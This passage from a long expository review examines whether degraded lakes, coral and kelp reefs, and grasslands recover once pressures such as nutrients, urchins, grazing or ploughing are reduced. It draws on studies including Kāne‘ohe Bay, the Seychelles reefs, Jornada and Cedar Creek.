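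Lowering the water level is mainly a way to catch fish. Ten of the projects in the review partly or completely emptied a lake or reservoir, and several of these removed every fish. Draining can work quickly. At IJzeren Man in the Netherlands, crews pumped out the water and removed sediment in 1989, and plants covered half the bottom within two months. But draining is practical only for small lakes, and the results may not last, as Zwemlust shows.

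### Whether one push is enough

A single treatment was sometimes enough, as at Lake Wingra, but usually was not. Managers removed fish in two or more rounds from five of the 28 lakes in the 2018 survey, and they kept removing fish from Finjasjön for 22 years. The review by Bernes and colleagues includes five lakes that managers treated again after a gap of at least about eight years. These counts are minimums because they leave out lakes that relapsed but were not treated again.

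Supporters of fish removal attribute relapses to an excessive nutrient supply rather than a failure of the method. In the Danish comparison, Søndergaard and colleagues name continuing high nutrient inputs as the probable main cause of relapse. The 2007 study adds internal loading and the lack of a stable plant community. This explanation fits the lake equation, in which no treatment of the water lasts if the nutrient supply is above the collapse threshold. Zwemlust also supports the argument, because the lake still turned turbid after nine years even though crews had removed every fish.

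The best test would compare similar lakes treated before and after nutrient cuts, but the existing data allow only a rough comparison. In the Danish study, all but four of the removals took place in lakes with more than 100 micrograms of phosphorus per litre, so it could not show how far phosphorus has to fall for the effects to last. Hilt and colleagues found lasting clear water only where phosphorus was below about 50 micrograms per litre in both spring and summer.

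That figure is less conclusive than it looks, because clear water itself lowers the phosphorus concentration. In Lake Væng, summer phosphorus fell from about 120 micrograms to 70 after the fish removals, with no known change in the phosphorus supply. A low concentration may therefore be partly a result of a stable clear regime as well as a cause of it. Measurements of the supply would be a better test, but few of these lakes have them.

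Some results also show that fish removal can clear a lake even when phosphorus is high. In the international review, chlorophyll fell most in lakes that started with the most phosphorus, although these lakes also had more algae to lose. Noorddiep, a small Dutch lake, stayed clear for at least eight years with 250 micrograms of phosphorus per litre. High phosphorus may still limit how long the clear water lasts.

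Eight years of clear water could also be part of a slow relapse, like those in the lake equation. Bernes and colleagues note that the slowest part of the food web sets the pace of such a relapse. This is usually the predatory fish, which can take a decade or more to adjust. Most clear periods in the record are no longer than that, so the 17 years at Lake Wingra and the 15 at Ormesby Great Broad are much stronger evidence of a lasting clear regime than the six or eight years recorded at a larger number of lakes.

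Nutrient cuts alone did not work much better. Of the 21 lakes that Hilt and colleagues classed as restored mainly by nutrient cuts, six became clear and stayed clear. Managers also removed fish from one of the six, Lake Wolderwijd, and in most of the others a fall in fish numbers or an invasion of mussels probably helped. Hilt and colleagues conclude that plants recover for good only when managers combine direct treatment with a lower nutrient supply.

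The combination may be both necessary and sufficient only within a narrow range of supply, though. The same study adapted PCLake to include the algae that grow on plant leaves and shade them. In the original model, both regimes are possible in a typical small lake between about 1 and 2 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day. In the new version, the range is only 1.06 to 1.3, which reduces the overshoot from about 50 per cent to 18 per cent. If the narrower range is realistic, managers who have cut the supply far enough for a single fish removal to last are already close to the level at which the lake would recover without one. Removing fish would then mainly make recovery happen sooner.

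Managers can also treat fish removal as regular maintenance. Søndergaard and colleagues recommend this for nutrient-rich lakes, and expect later rounds to be smaller because bream recover slowly. This may be reasonable where phosphorus is hard to cut because it comes from groundwater or scattered farmland. But the lake then depends on continued intervention, so its clear water is not evidence that it has returned to a self-sustaining regime.

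### Warm lakes

Almost all of this evidence comes from cool lakes. Fish removal faces a further problem in warm lakes, where small fish can breed for much of the year and their numbers can recover quickly. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The roles of the dominant small omnivorous fish in shallow lake restoration*, report that small omnivorous fish come to dominate some subtropical lakes after managers alter the fish stock. These fish also eat some of the underwater plants restoration is meant to bring back. Liu (2025), in *Restoration of eutrophic shallow lakes*, warns that cutting nutrients alone may not bring clear water back quickly in monsoon climates.

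Li and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring turbid eutrophic shallow lakes to a clear-water state*, tested a combined treatment on an isolated 4-hectare area of Lake Yanglan in subtropical China. They removed the fish, added lanthanum clay and an aluminium compound, and then planted underwater vegetation. The experiment ran from August 2017 to May 2018, so it ended just before summer, which the team considers the most difficult season. Summer rains can bring in more nutrients, heat can increase the release of nutrients from the sediment, and there may be fewer water fleas relative to the algae. The team therefore expects that keeping the water clear may require managers to thin out the fish periodically, repeat the chemical treatment, or both.

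## Coral and rocky reefs

Treating one town's sewage can often remove most of the pressure on a lake. Coral reefs usually face several pressures at once, including overfishing, pollution, disease and heat, and local managers cannot lower the sea's temperature. Kāne‘ohe Bay, on the Hawaiian island of O‘ahu, is one of the few places where people quickly removed a large source of pollution and kept records for decades afterwards.

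### Kāne‘ohe Bay after the sewage diversion

By the 1960s Kāne‘ohe Bay was receiving more and more sewage, along with soil washed from cleared land. *The unnatural history of Kāne‘ohe Bay* attributes extensive coral loss to this pollution, on reefs that dredging had already damaged. In the same decade *Dictyosphaeria cavernosa*, a native green seaweed, overgrew corals on the reef slopes.

In 1977 the authorities cut off the main source of sewage to Kāne‘ohe Bay. *Long-Term Record of Nutrient Concentrations in Kāne‘ohe Bay, O‘ahu, Hawai‘i* (Stimson, 2015) presents 48 years of measurements, which show that nutrient levels fell throughout the bay within 18 months and stayed low even though the surrounding population kept growing. The plankton and bottom-dwelling life soon improved, but seaweed remained abundant for almost 30 years.

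Then, between February and June 2006, the seaweed declined drastically across the whole bay, probably because an unusual 42 days of cloud and rain left it short of light. Corals at the same depths were apparently unaffected. The seaweed had not recovered two years later, and over the following decade it virtually disappeared while coral cover increased.

This sequence fits hysteresis well. The old regime did not return when nutrient input fell, but a brief shock later removed the seaweed, which did not grow back once sunny weather returned. Stimson suggests that the nutrient cut may have contributed to the collapse 29 years later, which is what the fold diagram predicts for a regime with reduced resilience.

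Lag is still possible, however. *Dictyosphaeria* can use nitrogen from the sediment beneath its mats, so its supply may have fallen more slowly than nutrient levels in the open water. Grazing may also have changed, because fish in the bay could feed on introduced seaweeds. Nobody can calculate the overshoot without a measured return threshold. If one shock was enough to clear the seaweed, divers might have achieved the same result decades earlier by removing it, as experimenters later did on small patches of reef in Moorea.

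### Seychelles after the 1998 bleaching

In 1998, unusually warm water killed more than 90 per cent of the live coral around the inner islands of Seychelles. Overheated corals bleach, meaning they lose the microscopic algae that supply most of their food, and many then die. Graham, Jennings and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting climate-driven regime shifts versus rebound potential in coral reefs*, followed 21 of these reefs from 1994 to 2011.

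Before the bleaching, hard coral covered 28 per cent of the seabed on average and seaweed 1 per cent. By 2011, 12 reefs were recovering, with 23 per cent coral and almost no seaweed. On the other nine, seaweed had reached 42 per cent and coral was still below 3 per cent.

The two groups had looked alike in 1994, so their coral cover gave no hint of what would happen. Five other features separated them:

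| Feature of the reef | Recovery more likely than a shift to seaweed |
|---|---|
| Young corals | More than 6.2 per square metre |
| Complexity of the reef surface before the bleaching | Score above 3.1, meaning widespread, moderately complex relief |
| Depth | More than 6.6 metres |
| Plant-eating fish | More than about 177 kilograms per hectare |
| Ratio of carbon to nitrogen in the seaweed | Above 38, a sign of low nutrients |

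A statistical model with all five features classified the reefs correctly 97 per cent of the time, and one with only depth and complexity did so 98 per cent of the time. These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy, because the team tested them on the same reefs it used to build them. But depth and complexity also helped distinguish coral reefs from seaweed reefs after disturbances in six other countries.

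Marine reserves, where fishing is banned, made no difference to which reefs recovered. This is weaker evidence against protecting fish than it seems, because fished areas still held 163 kilograms of plant-eating fish per hectare, close to the level at which recovery became more likely. Reserves held 279 kilograms per hectare. A ban might matter more where people have caught most of these fish.

Coral on the 12 recovering reefs increased very little for the first 7 to 10 years and then grew quickly. An observer who stopped surveying in 2005 could have concluded that all 21 reefs had failed to recover.

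A long lag is a less convincing explanation for the nine seaweed reefs, which were still moving away from their old state after 13 years. Coral larvae reached both groups of reefs in similar numbers, but fewer survived on the seaweed reefs, as we would expect from the feedbacks between seaweed and coral. But the heat may also have changed the sites themselves, because dead coral crumbles and a reef that has lost its structure no longer offers the conditions under which coral dominated before.

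### Jamaica and the loss of its urchins

Terence Hughes (1994) documented one of the most complete reef collapses on record. Between 1977 and 1993, average coral cover at sites along the Jamaican coast fell from 52 to 3 per cent, and seaweed cover rose from 4 to 92 per cent. Seaweed took over after the urchin disease described in the opening section.

Some urchins eventually came back. Peter Edmunds and Robert Carpenter (2001) surveyed five sites along 8 kilometres of Jamaica's north coast and found a shallow strip, about 60 metres wide on average, where seaweed was rare. Urchins there were ten times as dense as in the seaweed further out, and young corals were up to 11 times as dense. At Dairy Bull, a reef on the same coast, Joshua Idjadi and colleagues (2006) reported that coral cover doubled in nine years to about 54 per cent, while seaweed fell from 45 to 6 per cent.

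Ecologists disagree about what this record means. Steve Dudgeon and colleagues (2010) argued that the evidence from coral reefs is consistent with reefs having only one stable state under each set of conditions. On most Caribbean reefs, urchins remained scarce and people continued to fish, so seaweed would have persisted with or without hysteresis. Where the urchins returned, coral began to return too. On this view, managers should restore the old conditions and expect the reef to recover.

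Peter Mumby, Robert Steneck and Alan Hastings (2013) replied that much of the evidence against alternative stable states does not really test for them. Divers find reefs with every mixture of coral and seaweed, but this does not rule out two distinct regimes, because storms and bleaching strike so often that many of these reefs may still be moving towards one or the other.

The return of the urchins cannot settle the argument. In Mumby's reef model, coral recovers only if grazing rises to more than twice the level at which coral was lost. Urchins in the shallow strip were close to their density before the disease, which may have put grazing well above the thresholds for both loss and recovery, in which case both sides would predict recovery there. Dairy Bull is also ambiguous, because it still had about 27 per cent coral before its recovery, far more than the Jamaican average, and may never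 have crossed the divide between the coral and algal regimes.

A better test would compare reefs with the same intermediate amount of grazing, some starting with coral and others with seaweed. The Moorea cage experiments did this on a small scale, and the starting point mattered in the lagoon, but they do not show how common this is in the Caribbean. Managers need to know because it determines whether a modest increase in fish or urchins is enough to bring coral back.

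Dairy Bull's recovery was also fragile. Bleaching in 2005 killed much of the coral that had returned. In 2022, another disease outbreak killed urchins across much of the Caribbean.

### Urchins at collapse and return in kelp forests

On cooler coasts, urchins have the opposite effect. They eat kelp, the large brown seaweed that forms underwater forests, and can leave a barren, an expanse of almost bare rock. Kelp is the desired regime here, and urchin grazing is the pressure on it.

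In the marine record, Ling, Scheibling and colleagues (2015), in *Global regime shift dynamics of catastrophic sea urchin overgrazing*, come closest to measuring the gap between the thresholds for collapse and recovery. They combined more than 10,000 survey plots from 13 reef systems around the world with 57 observed shifts, 17 from seaweed to barren and 40 in the other direction. They measured urchins by weight rather than number because species differ greatly in size.

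Barrens formed at an average of 668 grams of urchins per square metre, excluding cases above 1,500 grams. Seaweed recovered at an average of 71 grams, excluding cases where no urchins remained. The overshoot is therefore (668 − 71)/668, or 89 per cent. Allowing for one standard error in each average gives a range of roughly 84 to 93 per cent.

This figure depends on which observations are included. With all of them, the averages are 2,640 grams at collapse and 34 at return, an overshoot of 99 per cent. Ling and colleagues excluded some because a reef with several kilograms of urchins per square metre probably passed its collapse threshold long ago, and a reef without urchins shows only that seaweed recovers when nothing eats it.

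For the same reason, even 89 per cent may be too high. If kelp collapses at 668 grams of urchins, its threshold could be anywhere below that. If it recovers after divers have reduced the urchins to 71 grams, it might also have recovered at 150. Both errors make the gap look wider than it is. Few of the 13 systems had good observations of both collapse and recovery, so the averages also come from different urchins and seaweeds.

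Averaging does not explain all of the hysteresis, however. In the surveys, barrens persisted with fewer urchins than some intact kelp forests contained. Urchins survive the loss of kelp by eating the thin crusts of algae and small animals left on the rock. Without kelp fronds sweeping across the bottom, waves dislodge fewer urchins, and they eat young kelp before it can grow. Some barrens in Japan have lasted for more than 80 years. Urchins can live for up to 50 years on barren ground, so a barren that has lasted only two or three decades is weaker evidence of a stable regime.

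On average, kelp took about 6 months to disappear once there were enough urchins to cause a collapse, and about 18 months to recover once there were few enough to allow it. The decline usually starts much earlier, though. In eastern Tasmania, young long-spined urchins spend five to seven years hidden in crevices before they graze in the open, and a population averages about 20 years old when it overgrazes the kelp. Managers there may have many years to act before the visible collapse.

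### Culling urchins and restoring their predators

Culling is the most direct way to reach the return threshold. Volunteer divers in south-western Hokkaido, for example, have removed urchins from a barren to restore its kelp. Going by the averages from Ling and colleagues, divers would have to remove 93 per cent of the urchins from a barren with 1,000 grams per square metre to reach the threshold of 71 grams, and 97 per cent from one with 2,640 grams. Removing only half might use up the budget without bringing back the kelp.

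Where kelp spores are still available nearby, a thorough cull of urchins can bring the forest back within a couple of years. Whether the forest lasts depends on how many young urchins arrive and survive. Intact kelp shelters small predators that eat young urchins, so the restored forest may help keep urchin numbers down, but culling could still have to be repeated if larvae keep arriving.

Rebuilding predator populations addresses the cause more directly. Where sea otters recolonised parts of Alaska and western Canada, they ate most of the large urchins and kelp spread again. Kelp also replaced barrens in New Zealand's Leigh marine reserve after a fishing ban allowed snapper and rock lobsters to recover. Recovery through predators takes time because it happens in several stages. Russell Babcock and colleagues (2010) compared long records from marine reserves and found that protected species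 began to respond after about 5 years on average, while indirect effects on other species took about 13 years.

Predators that could protect a kelp forest may still fail to restore one, because protection requires keeping urchins below about 668 grams, while restoration requires reducing them to about 71. Ling and colleagues point out that restoration is also harder because urchins on barrens are less palatable and have longer protective spines, and predators are scarcer there. The difference between the two urchin levels may therefore underestimate how many more lobsters or fish are needed for restoration than for protection.

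This also affects the meaning of the 89 per cent figure. Urchins are partly an outside pressure and partly a product of the barren. The pressures managers can regulate are usually fishing for urchin predators and harvesting urchins, but nobody has measured how far predator fishing would have to fall for kelp to return.

### Planting corals and clearing seaweed

In coral gardening, the most common method of coral planting, divers grow fragments of coral in an underwater nursery and then attach them to the reef. Lisa Boström-Einarsson and colleagues (2020) reviewed several hundred projects and found that typically 60 to 70 per cent of the planted corals had survived. But most projects had monitored their corals for less than 18 months, and the median project covered only 100 square metres. A coral that survives for a year may die in the next hot summer, and its survival does not show that the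 surrounding reef has recovered.

The best results come from sites that lacked only one thing needed for recovery. At a reef in the Philippines where almost no young corals settled naturally, researchers released coral larvae onto rock covered in algae. Peixoto, Voolstra and colleagues (2024) report in *The critical role of coral reef restoration in a changing world* that the corals were large enough to breed within two to three years, while plots without added larvae did not recover. By the definitions used earlier, this reef's decline was closer to a permanent loss than to hysteresis.

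Blast fishing had reduced much of the coral at Hope Reef in Indonesia to loose rubble, on which young corals rarely survived. To give corals a firm surface, a restoration team covered the rubble with steel frames and attached coral fragments to them. Over four years, the reef's carbonate budget, the rate at which it builds limestone minus the rate at which it erodes, tripled and became comparable to that of healthy reefs nearby.

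Planting coral, like removing fish from lakes, works less well if the original pressure continues. Coral Reef Alliance's *What is Coral Restoration, and Can it Save Coral Reefs?* warns that survival is often low where sewage, soil runoff or overfishing still affect the reef.

Clearing seaweed can be more effective if grazers then keep it down. Kāne‘ohe Bay developed a serious problem with invasive seaweeds, separate from *Dictyosphaeria*. Brian Neilson and colleagues (2018) treated two patch reefs there with a total area of 2.4 hectares. Divers removed about 19,000 kilograms of seaweed with the help of an underwater vacuum, and the team then released about 99,000 hatchery-raised young urchins, roughly four per square metre. Invasive seaweed cover fell by 85 per cent over two years. The treated area was much larger than the Moorea clearings, but the study had only two treated reefs and two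 untreated ones, and it ended too soon to show whether corals would fill the space.

Urchin restocking carries a risk in the Caribbean, where the 2022 disease could return. A reef that depends on one species of grazer would lose its protection again, as Jamaica's reefs did in the 1980s.

### Whether coral planting can be scaled up

Successful projects are tiny compared with the area of reef lost. *Restoration cannot be scaled up globally to save reefs from loss* (Mulà, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 11,700 square kilometres of reef, some 14 per cent of the world's coral, were degraded between 2009 and 2018. The largest successes it mentions cover at most 8 hectares. Restoring a tenth of the degraded area would take more than 14,000 projects of that size and would offset only about one year of loss at that decade's average rate.

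They calculate that restoring this tenth would cost between US$1 billion and US$16.7 trillion. The range is so wide because published costs run from US$6,000 to US$143 million per hectare, depending on the method, the site and local wages. The lower total seems slightly too high, since 117,000 hectares at US$6,000 each is about US$700 million. The estimate of US$3.3 billion for coral gardening is more useful. It is a large sum for conservation, roughly 13 times the US$258 million that funders spent on all coral restoration over a decade, but raising it is not obviously impossible.

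Unpredictability is therefore a stronger part of the argument than cost, because more money will not reliably produce more reef if nobody can predict where planting will work. Mulà and colleagues also cite a failure rate of 30 to 40 per cent, and could not determine what distinguishes the successes. Their statistical models included planting method, local human pressures, coral diversity and heat exposure, but explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in survival. Projects had monitored their corals for between less than a month and 12 years, so the data may have been too inconsistent to reveal a pattern.

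Heat is the most serious obstacle. Within five years of restoration, 57 per cent of the sites had at least one spell of heat severe enough to trigger a bleaching alert. Planters also tended to choose reefs close to towns, which are easy to reach but more exposed to pollution and fishing.

Peixoto and colleagues had already answered similar criticisms. They argue that many failed projects were experiments designed to find out quickly what does not work, so it is unfair to count them as failures of restoration in general. They also reject the charge that planting distracts from climate change, and say that restorers have always also called for lower emissions. Many projects aim to protect the fishery, coastline or tourist business of a community that depends on a reef and cannot wait for global emissions to fall.

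The defence is persuasive for local projects but does not answer the argument about scale. A hectare of living reef can be worth its cost to people who live nearby even if planting never offsets global losses. The comparison plots in the Philippines also provide better evidence than survival rates alone, because they show what would have happened without the intervention. Many of the article's contributors run or advise restoration organisations, so they know the work in detail but also have a reason to emphasise its successes.

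The disagreement has continued since the 2025 paper. Mongabay (2025) reports that David Suggett, a marine biologist who co-wrote the earlier defence, and Nadeem Nazurally, a leading supporter of restoration in Mauritius, cautioned against dismissing restoration while threats to reefs are increasing. It also reports that a government audit of coral restoration in Mauritius that year produced disappointing results.

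### Restoration in a warming sea

Restoration usually aims for conditions a site once had. For many reefs, those conditions no longer exist. A manager can return pollution and fishing to 1970 levels, but the water will still be warmer than it was then.

Warming shifts the whole curve on the fold diagram. Corals weakened by heat need cleaner water and more grazing to persist, so they collapse at lower levels of pollution or fishing, and those levels probably have to fall further before the corals can recover. If the water becomes hot enough, the curve no longer includes a stable coral-dominated state. Planted corals may then survive for a few years, but they cannot restore a lasting coral regime.

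Repeated heatwaves can prevent recovery even without a fold. The recovering reefs in Seychelles needed 13 years to approach their earlier coral cover. Hughes and colleagues (2018) examined 100 reefs worldwide and found that the median interval between severe bleaching events had shrunk to about 6 years. At that rate, even a reef with healthy feedbacks and no seaweed would lose coral faster than the coral could regrow. An observer might mistake this for hysteresis, although the cause would be a pressure that never stayed low long enough.

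Mulà and colleagues estimate when restored reefs will face enough heat to kill most of their corals, assuming an intermediate path for greenhouse gas emissions. They set this level at 20 degree-weeks of accumulated heat in a year, equivalent to water 2°C above the bleaching threshold for ten weeks. On average, restored sites first reach it in 2063, and almost all reach it by 2100. A project started now could therefore benefit some sites for several decades, but only if its corals survive the milder heatwaves before then.

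On rocky reefs, warmer water allowed the long-spined urchin to spread south to eastern Tasmania, where it began to overgraze the kelp. Divers can remove the adults, but the sea is no longer cold enough to keep the species out. Keeping the kelp may require repeated culls or enough large predators to keep urchin numbers down.

Restorers have begun to describe more modest aims. Suggett, Goergen and colleagues (2025), in *A user’s guide to coral reef restoration terminologies*, distinguish ecological restoration from rehabilitation, which aims to recover useful functions, such as fisheries or coastal protection, without recreating the original community. A reef of a few heat-tolerant species could count as a successful rehabilitation even if most of the original species were missing. Vardi and Levy (2025), in *The Coral Restoration Consortium*, describe an even more modest aim, a race to preserve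 what people can as the climate changes.

Restorers had spent years planting elkhorn and staghorn coral in Florida when a marine heatwave struck in 2023. Derek Manzello and colleagues (2025) reported that it killed at least 97 per cent of the colonies of both species that they surveyed in the Florida Keys and the Dry Tortugas. Peixoto and colleagues report that restorers had collected fragments of all 167 known genetic types of wild Florida elkhorn coral and kept them in tanks on land. These fragments can be used for future planting, but returning them to the same reefs would expose them to the same heat.

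## Grasslands and rangelands

A rancher can remove the main pressure on a pasture within days by selling the livestock, whereas local managers can't cool the sea around a reef. Farmers have also abandoned fields over huge areas, which ended the ploughing there. Grasslands therefore show what happens when a pressure falls to zero and stays there, which is rare in lakes because some phosphorus always flows in.

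### From stocking rates to states and transitions

For much of the twentieth century, American range managers assumed that each site had one natural plant community and would steadily return to it if left alone. They thought grazing pushed the vegetation the other way, so a manager could hold a pasture in any condition by choosing the number of animals, and improve it by removing some. On the earlier diagram, this model is a single line with no fold.

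Westoby, Walker and Noy-Meir (1989), in *Opportunistic management for rangelands not at equilibrium*, listed many cases that did not fit. Desert shrubland and grassland often did not change at all after livestock left. In regions with strongly seasonal rain, grazing replaced perennial grasses with annuals, and the perennials often failed to return when grazing stopped.

They proposed a state-and-transition model, which is a catalogue instead of an equation. It lists the states a site can be in, the combination of weather and management that each transition needs, and the moments when a manager can bring about a good transition or prevent a bad one. Their catalogue for semi-arid woodland in eastern Australia includes these changes:

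| Change | What it needs | How often, or how soon |
|---|---|---|
| Shrub seedlings fill open grassland | Two or more very wet years | 2 to 5 times a century |
| Seedlings die and the grassland survives | Fire, or competition from grass | Before the shrubs mature, in 10 to 20 years |
| Dense shrubs burn | Enough rain to grow fuel, then a fire | Possible 2 to 30 times a century, depending on the site |
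| Burnt shrubland becomes grassland again | A second fire | Before the shrubs recover, in 5 to 15 years |

Livestock can prevent any of these fires by eating the fuel. A manager who spots the seedlings has 6 to 12 months' notice that a burn is needed, and has to leave much of that season's forage ungrazed to fuel it. Once shrubs have taken over, the rancher is probably short of money and so even less willing to burn forage.

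In this model, the timing of grazing matters as much as the amount. Removing every animal for one critical season may achieve more than keeping slightly fewer animals every year. Westoby and colleagues suggested that governments give ranchers larger but less frequent payments, though they recognised that many ranchers would need the money at the same time.

A partial cut in grazing can do harm. In the tall grasslands of South Africa, a small herd can pick out the palatable grasses and leave the unpalatable ones, which then take over. Overgrazed land may recover if all or nearly all the animals are removed, but a smaller cut risks a shift to unpalatable grass that is much harder to reverse. In the lake equation, by contrast, too small a cut fails to restore the lake but does no harm.

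Westoby and colleagues chose states for their importance to managers, and allowed entries based on anything from a long experiment to an experienced rancher's opinion, so a catalogue of states does not prove that they are alternative stable states in the stricter sense used earlier. Walker and Westoby (2011), in *States and Transitions*, describe the earlier paper's influence as surprising, given the journal's small readership.

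### Fencing out livestock in the Chihuahuan Desert

Over the past 150 years, shrubs such as mesquite and creosote bush have replaced much of the grass in the Chihuahuan Desert of Mexico and the United States. Between 1915 and 1932, researchers at the Jornada Experimental Range in New Mexico marked permanent plots inside and outside fences that kept livestock out. Gibbens and Beck report in *Increase in number of dominant plants and dominance-classes on a grassland* that by 1981 black grama, a valuable forage grass, had disappeared from every plot it once dominated, including those that had been free of livestock for about fifty years or more.

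The two sites described earlier, where grass returned after 39 years without cattle but not after 20, are more encouraging. According to *Timescale of Perennial Grass Recovery in Desertified Arid Grasslands Following Livestock Removal*, nearly all the increase at the 39-year site came late in that period, suggesting a long lag. The Jornada plots may have needed more than extra time, though, because black grama spreads mainly by runners and rarely establishes from seed. Once the last plants die, the grass may not return however long the wait.

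Livestock may also no longer be the main pressure. In a more recent exclusion experiment in the same desert, mesquite spread over 25 years whether or not animals could reach the plots, and its growth depended mainly on climate. Keeping out cattle and African oryx, at their current numbers, barely changed the cover of perennial grass. Native rabbits and hares did limit the grass, by an amount that varied with the weather, so removing cattle from such land does not end all grazing.

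Another Jornada experiment combined less grazing with shrub cutting. In 1939, workers cut the main shrubs at ground level on some plots about 21 metres square in an area of creosote bush. They also used wire fences to keep rabbits and hares out of some plots. They cut the shrubs again in 1947, 1956, 1960 and 1967. By then, 28 years after the first cut, black grama and another important grass had shown no clear benefit. A gain was evident about 50 years after the first cut, but nobody appears to have measured the plots between 1967 and 1989, so the grasses may have started to respond sooner.

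That is much slower than in lakes, where the water usually cleared within a few years of fish removal or not at all.

### Clearing shrubs and paying for it

Ranchers in the American West usually clear shrubs with herbicide, fire or heavy machinery. *Brush Management as a Rangeland Conservation Strategy* (Archer, Davies and colleagues, 2011) reviewed the results. More than 80 per cent of the studies sampled reported more growth of grass and other non-woody plants, and on productive land this growth typically increased three- to fivefold.

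The benefit takes time to appear. In the first year, about half the treated sites had more non-woody growth and half had less. The gain became more consistent after the second year, peaked in the fifth and then shrank, although only two or three of the 13 studies in this comparison had data beyond the fifth year. How soon managers need to clear the land again depends mainly on the shrub:

| Shrub | How long the effects of clearing last (years) | When to treat again (years) |
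|---|---|---|
| Velvet mesquite | 5 to 20 | 4 to 12 |
| Honey mesquite | 10 to 25 | 4 to 12 |
| Big sagebrush | More than 25 | 20 to 30 |
| Creosote bush | More than 40 | More than 30 |

The longest durations are apparently projections, since the underlying studies lasted 14 to 17 years for creosote bush and 20 years for sagebrush. Controlling mesquite increases forage the most, but mesquite also returns soonest.

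These relapses resemble those in lakes that continued to receive too much phosphorus. Clearing removes shrubs but doesn't change the heavy grazing and lack of fire that let them spread. Archer and colleagues describe clearing shrubs without changing grazing as treating the symptoms. They warn that removing livestock is unlikely to reverse the spread of shrubs and may even speed it up on land with a long history of heavy grazing. Managers therefore usually need to clear the shrubs and then leave enough grass to carry regular fires.

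Both measures may fail where the soil has eroded. Runoff and erosion increase when desert grassland turns to creosote bush, but Archer and colleagues found no study showing that clearing the shrubs reverses this. In some deserts, the remaining fertile soil is concentrated beneath the shrubs. In one study, the top 5 centimetres of soil under shrubs killed by herbicide lost, over about 40 years, 67 to 106 per cent of the carbon and nitrogen that had built up there. Studies on the southern Great Plains found no such loss, so the risk depends on the site. Where the risk exists, clearing shrubs without quickly establishing new plants could leave the land worse off.

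The cost of clearing shrubs is hard to justify by livestock income alone. On the Edwards Plateau in Texas, clearing cost 7 to 31 per cent more than it earned from livestock. In New Mexico, clearing sagebrush paid only if public agencies covered 30 per cent of the cost, assuming that a month's grazing for one cow was worth US$7 in 2003 prices. Most landowners who clear shrubs receive public money. The case for clearing is stronger if wildlife and other benefits count, but these are harder to price. In a later chapter, Archer and others call the results since the 1940s mixed and their cost-effectiveness questionable.

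### A century after the plough

Ploughing does more damage than grazing because it destroys roots and buried buds as well as leaves. At Cedar Creek in Minnesota, ecologists surveyed plants over 37 years in 20 fields that farmers had abandoned at different dates, and in never-ploughed grassland nearby. Their diversity index combined the number of species in a plot with how evenly those species shared it.

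| Time since farming stopped | Plant diversity, compared with unploughed land | Plant growth, compared with unploughed land |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 38% | 34% |
| 91 years | 73% | 53% |

Diversity increased ever more slowly. If the trend continued, the fields would need more than two centuries to reach 80 per cent of the diversity on unploughed land and more than seven centuries to reach 90 per cent. The increase in plant growth was too small to distinguish from chance.

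The comparison depends heavily on ten plots in one unploughed grassland, but a wider survey of 18 unploughed plots and 26 former fields also found more species on the unploughed land. The main comparison may understate the lost diversity, because the unploughed grassland was losing species too, perhaps because of nitrogen from the air and from fertilised plots a metre away. The figure for plant growth is less certain, because farmers may have chosen the best land to plough, or stray fertiliser may have boosted growth on the unploughed plots.

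Poor soil probably explains much of the shortfall in growth. Johannes Knops and David Tilman (2000) estimated that farming at Cedar Creek had removed 75 per cent of the soil's nitrogen and 89 per cent of its carbon. They predicted that nitrogen would take 180 years, and carbon 230 years, to return to 95 per cent of their original levels. The abandoned fields had too little nitrogen, unlike the plots in the fertiliser experiments described earlier, where too much nitrogen kept diversity low. Reducing a pressure further cannot replace the lost nitrogen and carbon.

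A less severe disturbance at the same reserve had a different effect. *Ecosystem recovery from disturbance depends on nutrient supply rate* describes two decades of measurements after an episode of intensive agricultural disturbance. Without added nutrients, plant growth soon returned to its earlier level. Diversity on the unfertilised plots began to rise only after 15 years, so a ten-year study would have recorded the recovery in growth but missed the change in diversity.

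The order of recovery therefore depends on what the disturbance removed. Plants may cover the ground within a few years, but productive soil and a full set of species take much longer, and either can lag behind the other.

### Why old grasslands return so slowly

Cedar Creek has sandy, infertile soil and might be unusually slow to recover. Nerlekar and Veldman (2020), in *High plant diversity and slow assembly of old-growth grasslands*, looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They used 31 studies on six continents to compare old grasslands with grasslands that had regrown after ploughing, tree planting or other destruction. The regrown grasslands had 37 per cent fewer plant species on average, and they had more species than the old grassland beside them in only two of the 31 studies.

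They estimated that a regrown grassland needs at least 160 years to regain its former number of species, with an average of about 1,400 years. The average is very rough because it extends the trend to more than five times the age of the oldest regrown grassland in the data, which was 251 years old. Age also explained only about 4 per cent of the variation between sites. The same analysis found, more reliably, that regrown grasslands had about 84 per cent of the expected number of species after 251 years.

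Counting species also overstates the recovery. In the ten studies that compared species lists, a regrown grassland with as many species as its old neighbour would be only about 43 per cent similar to it. Some of the species counted are weedy plants. The missing species are often perennials that store food underground and resprout after fire or grazing. Many of them produce few lasting seeds and spread them only a short distance, so they cannot easily return after a plough has destroyed their roots. The ecologist Katharine Suding, senior author of a 2022 review, also concluded that these characteristics take centuries to redevelop, according to The Wildlife Society's *Grassland recovery doesn't happen overnight*.

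Underwater plants returned much more easily in Müggelsee, where they could spread from stands that had survived in the shallows. A ploughed field may have no comparable surviving plants.

A study published in August 2026 by Ashish Nerlekar and an international team suggests that missing seed is not the only obstacle to recovery. The team compared the traits of 742 plant species in old and regrown grasslands. Michigan State University's *Why ancient grasslands, once plowed, don’t grow back the same* reports that old grasslands had more slow-growing perennials with tough leaves, while regrown ones had more fast-growing species that were naturally taller and better at capturing light. At one site, the plants in the regrown grassland were still taller after 300 years.

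If tall, fast-growing plants shade out slower ones and then replace themselves, this feedback could keep the old community from returning even where seed is available. That would be closer to hysteresis than to permanent loss. The survey does not show which occurred, because it compared existing grasslands without adding the missing species. Lars Brudvig, a co-author of the study, recommends both sowing and transplanting. Transplants would skip the seedling stage, when slow-growing plants are probably easiest to shade out, so a trial comparing the two methods could help show whether lack of seed or shading is the greater obstacle.

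### Seeding after fire in the Great Basin

In the Great Basin, a dry region centred on Nevada, the obstacle to recovery is cheatgrass, an annual grass introduced from Eurasia. It sprouts in autumn or early spring, uses up water before many native plants start to grow, and dries out by early summer. It fills the bare gaps that used to stop fires from spreading between shrubs. Fire kills big sagebrush, which cannot resprout, while cheatgrass grows back from seed within a year. Bethany Bradley and colleagues (2018) found that land with plenty of cheatgrass was twice as likely to burn between 2000 and 2014 as land with little, and four times as likely to burn more than once.

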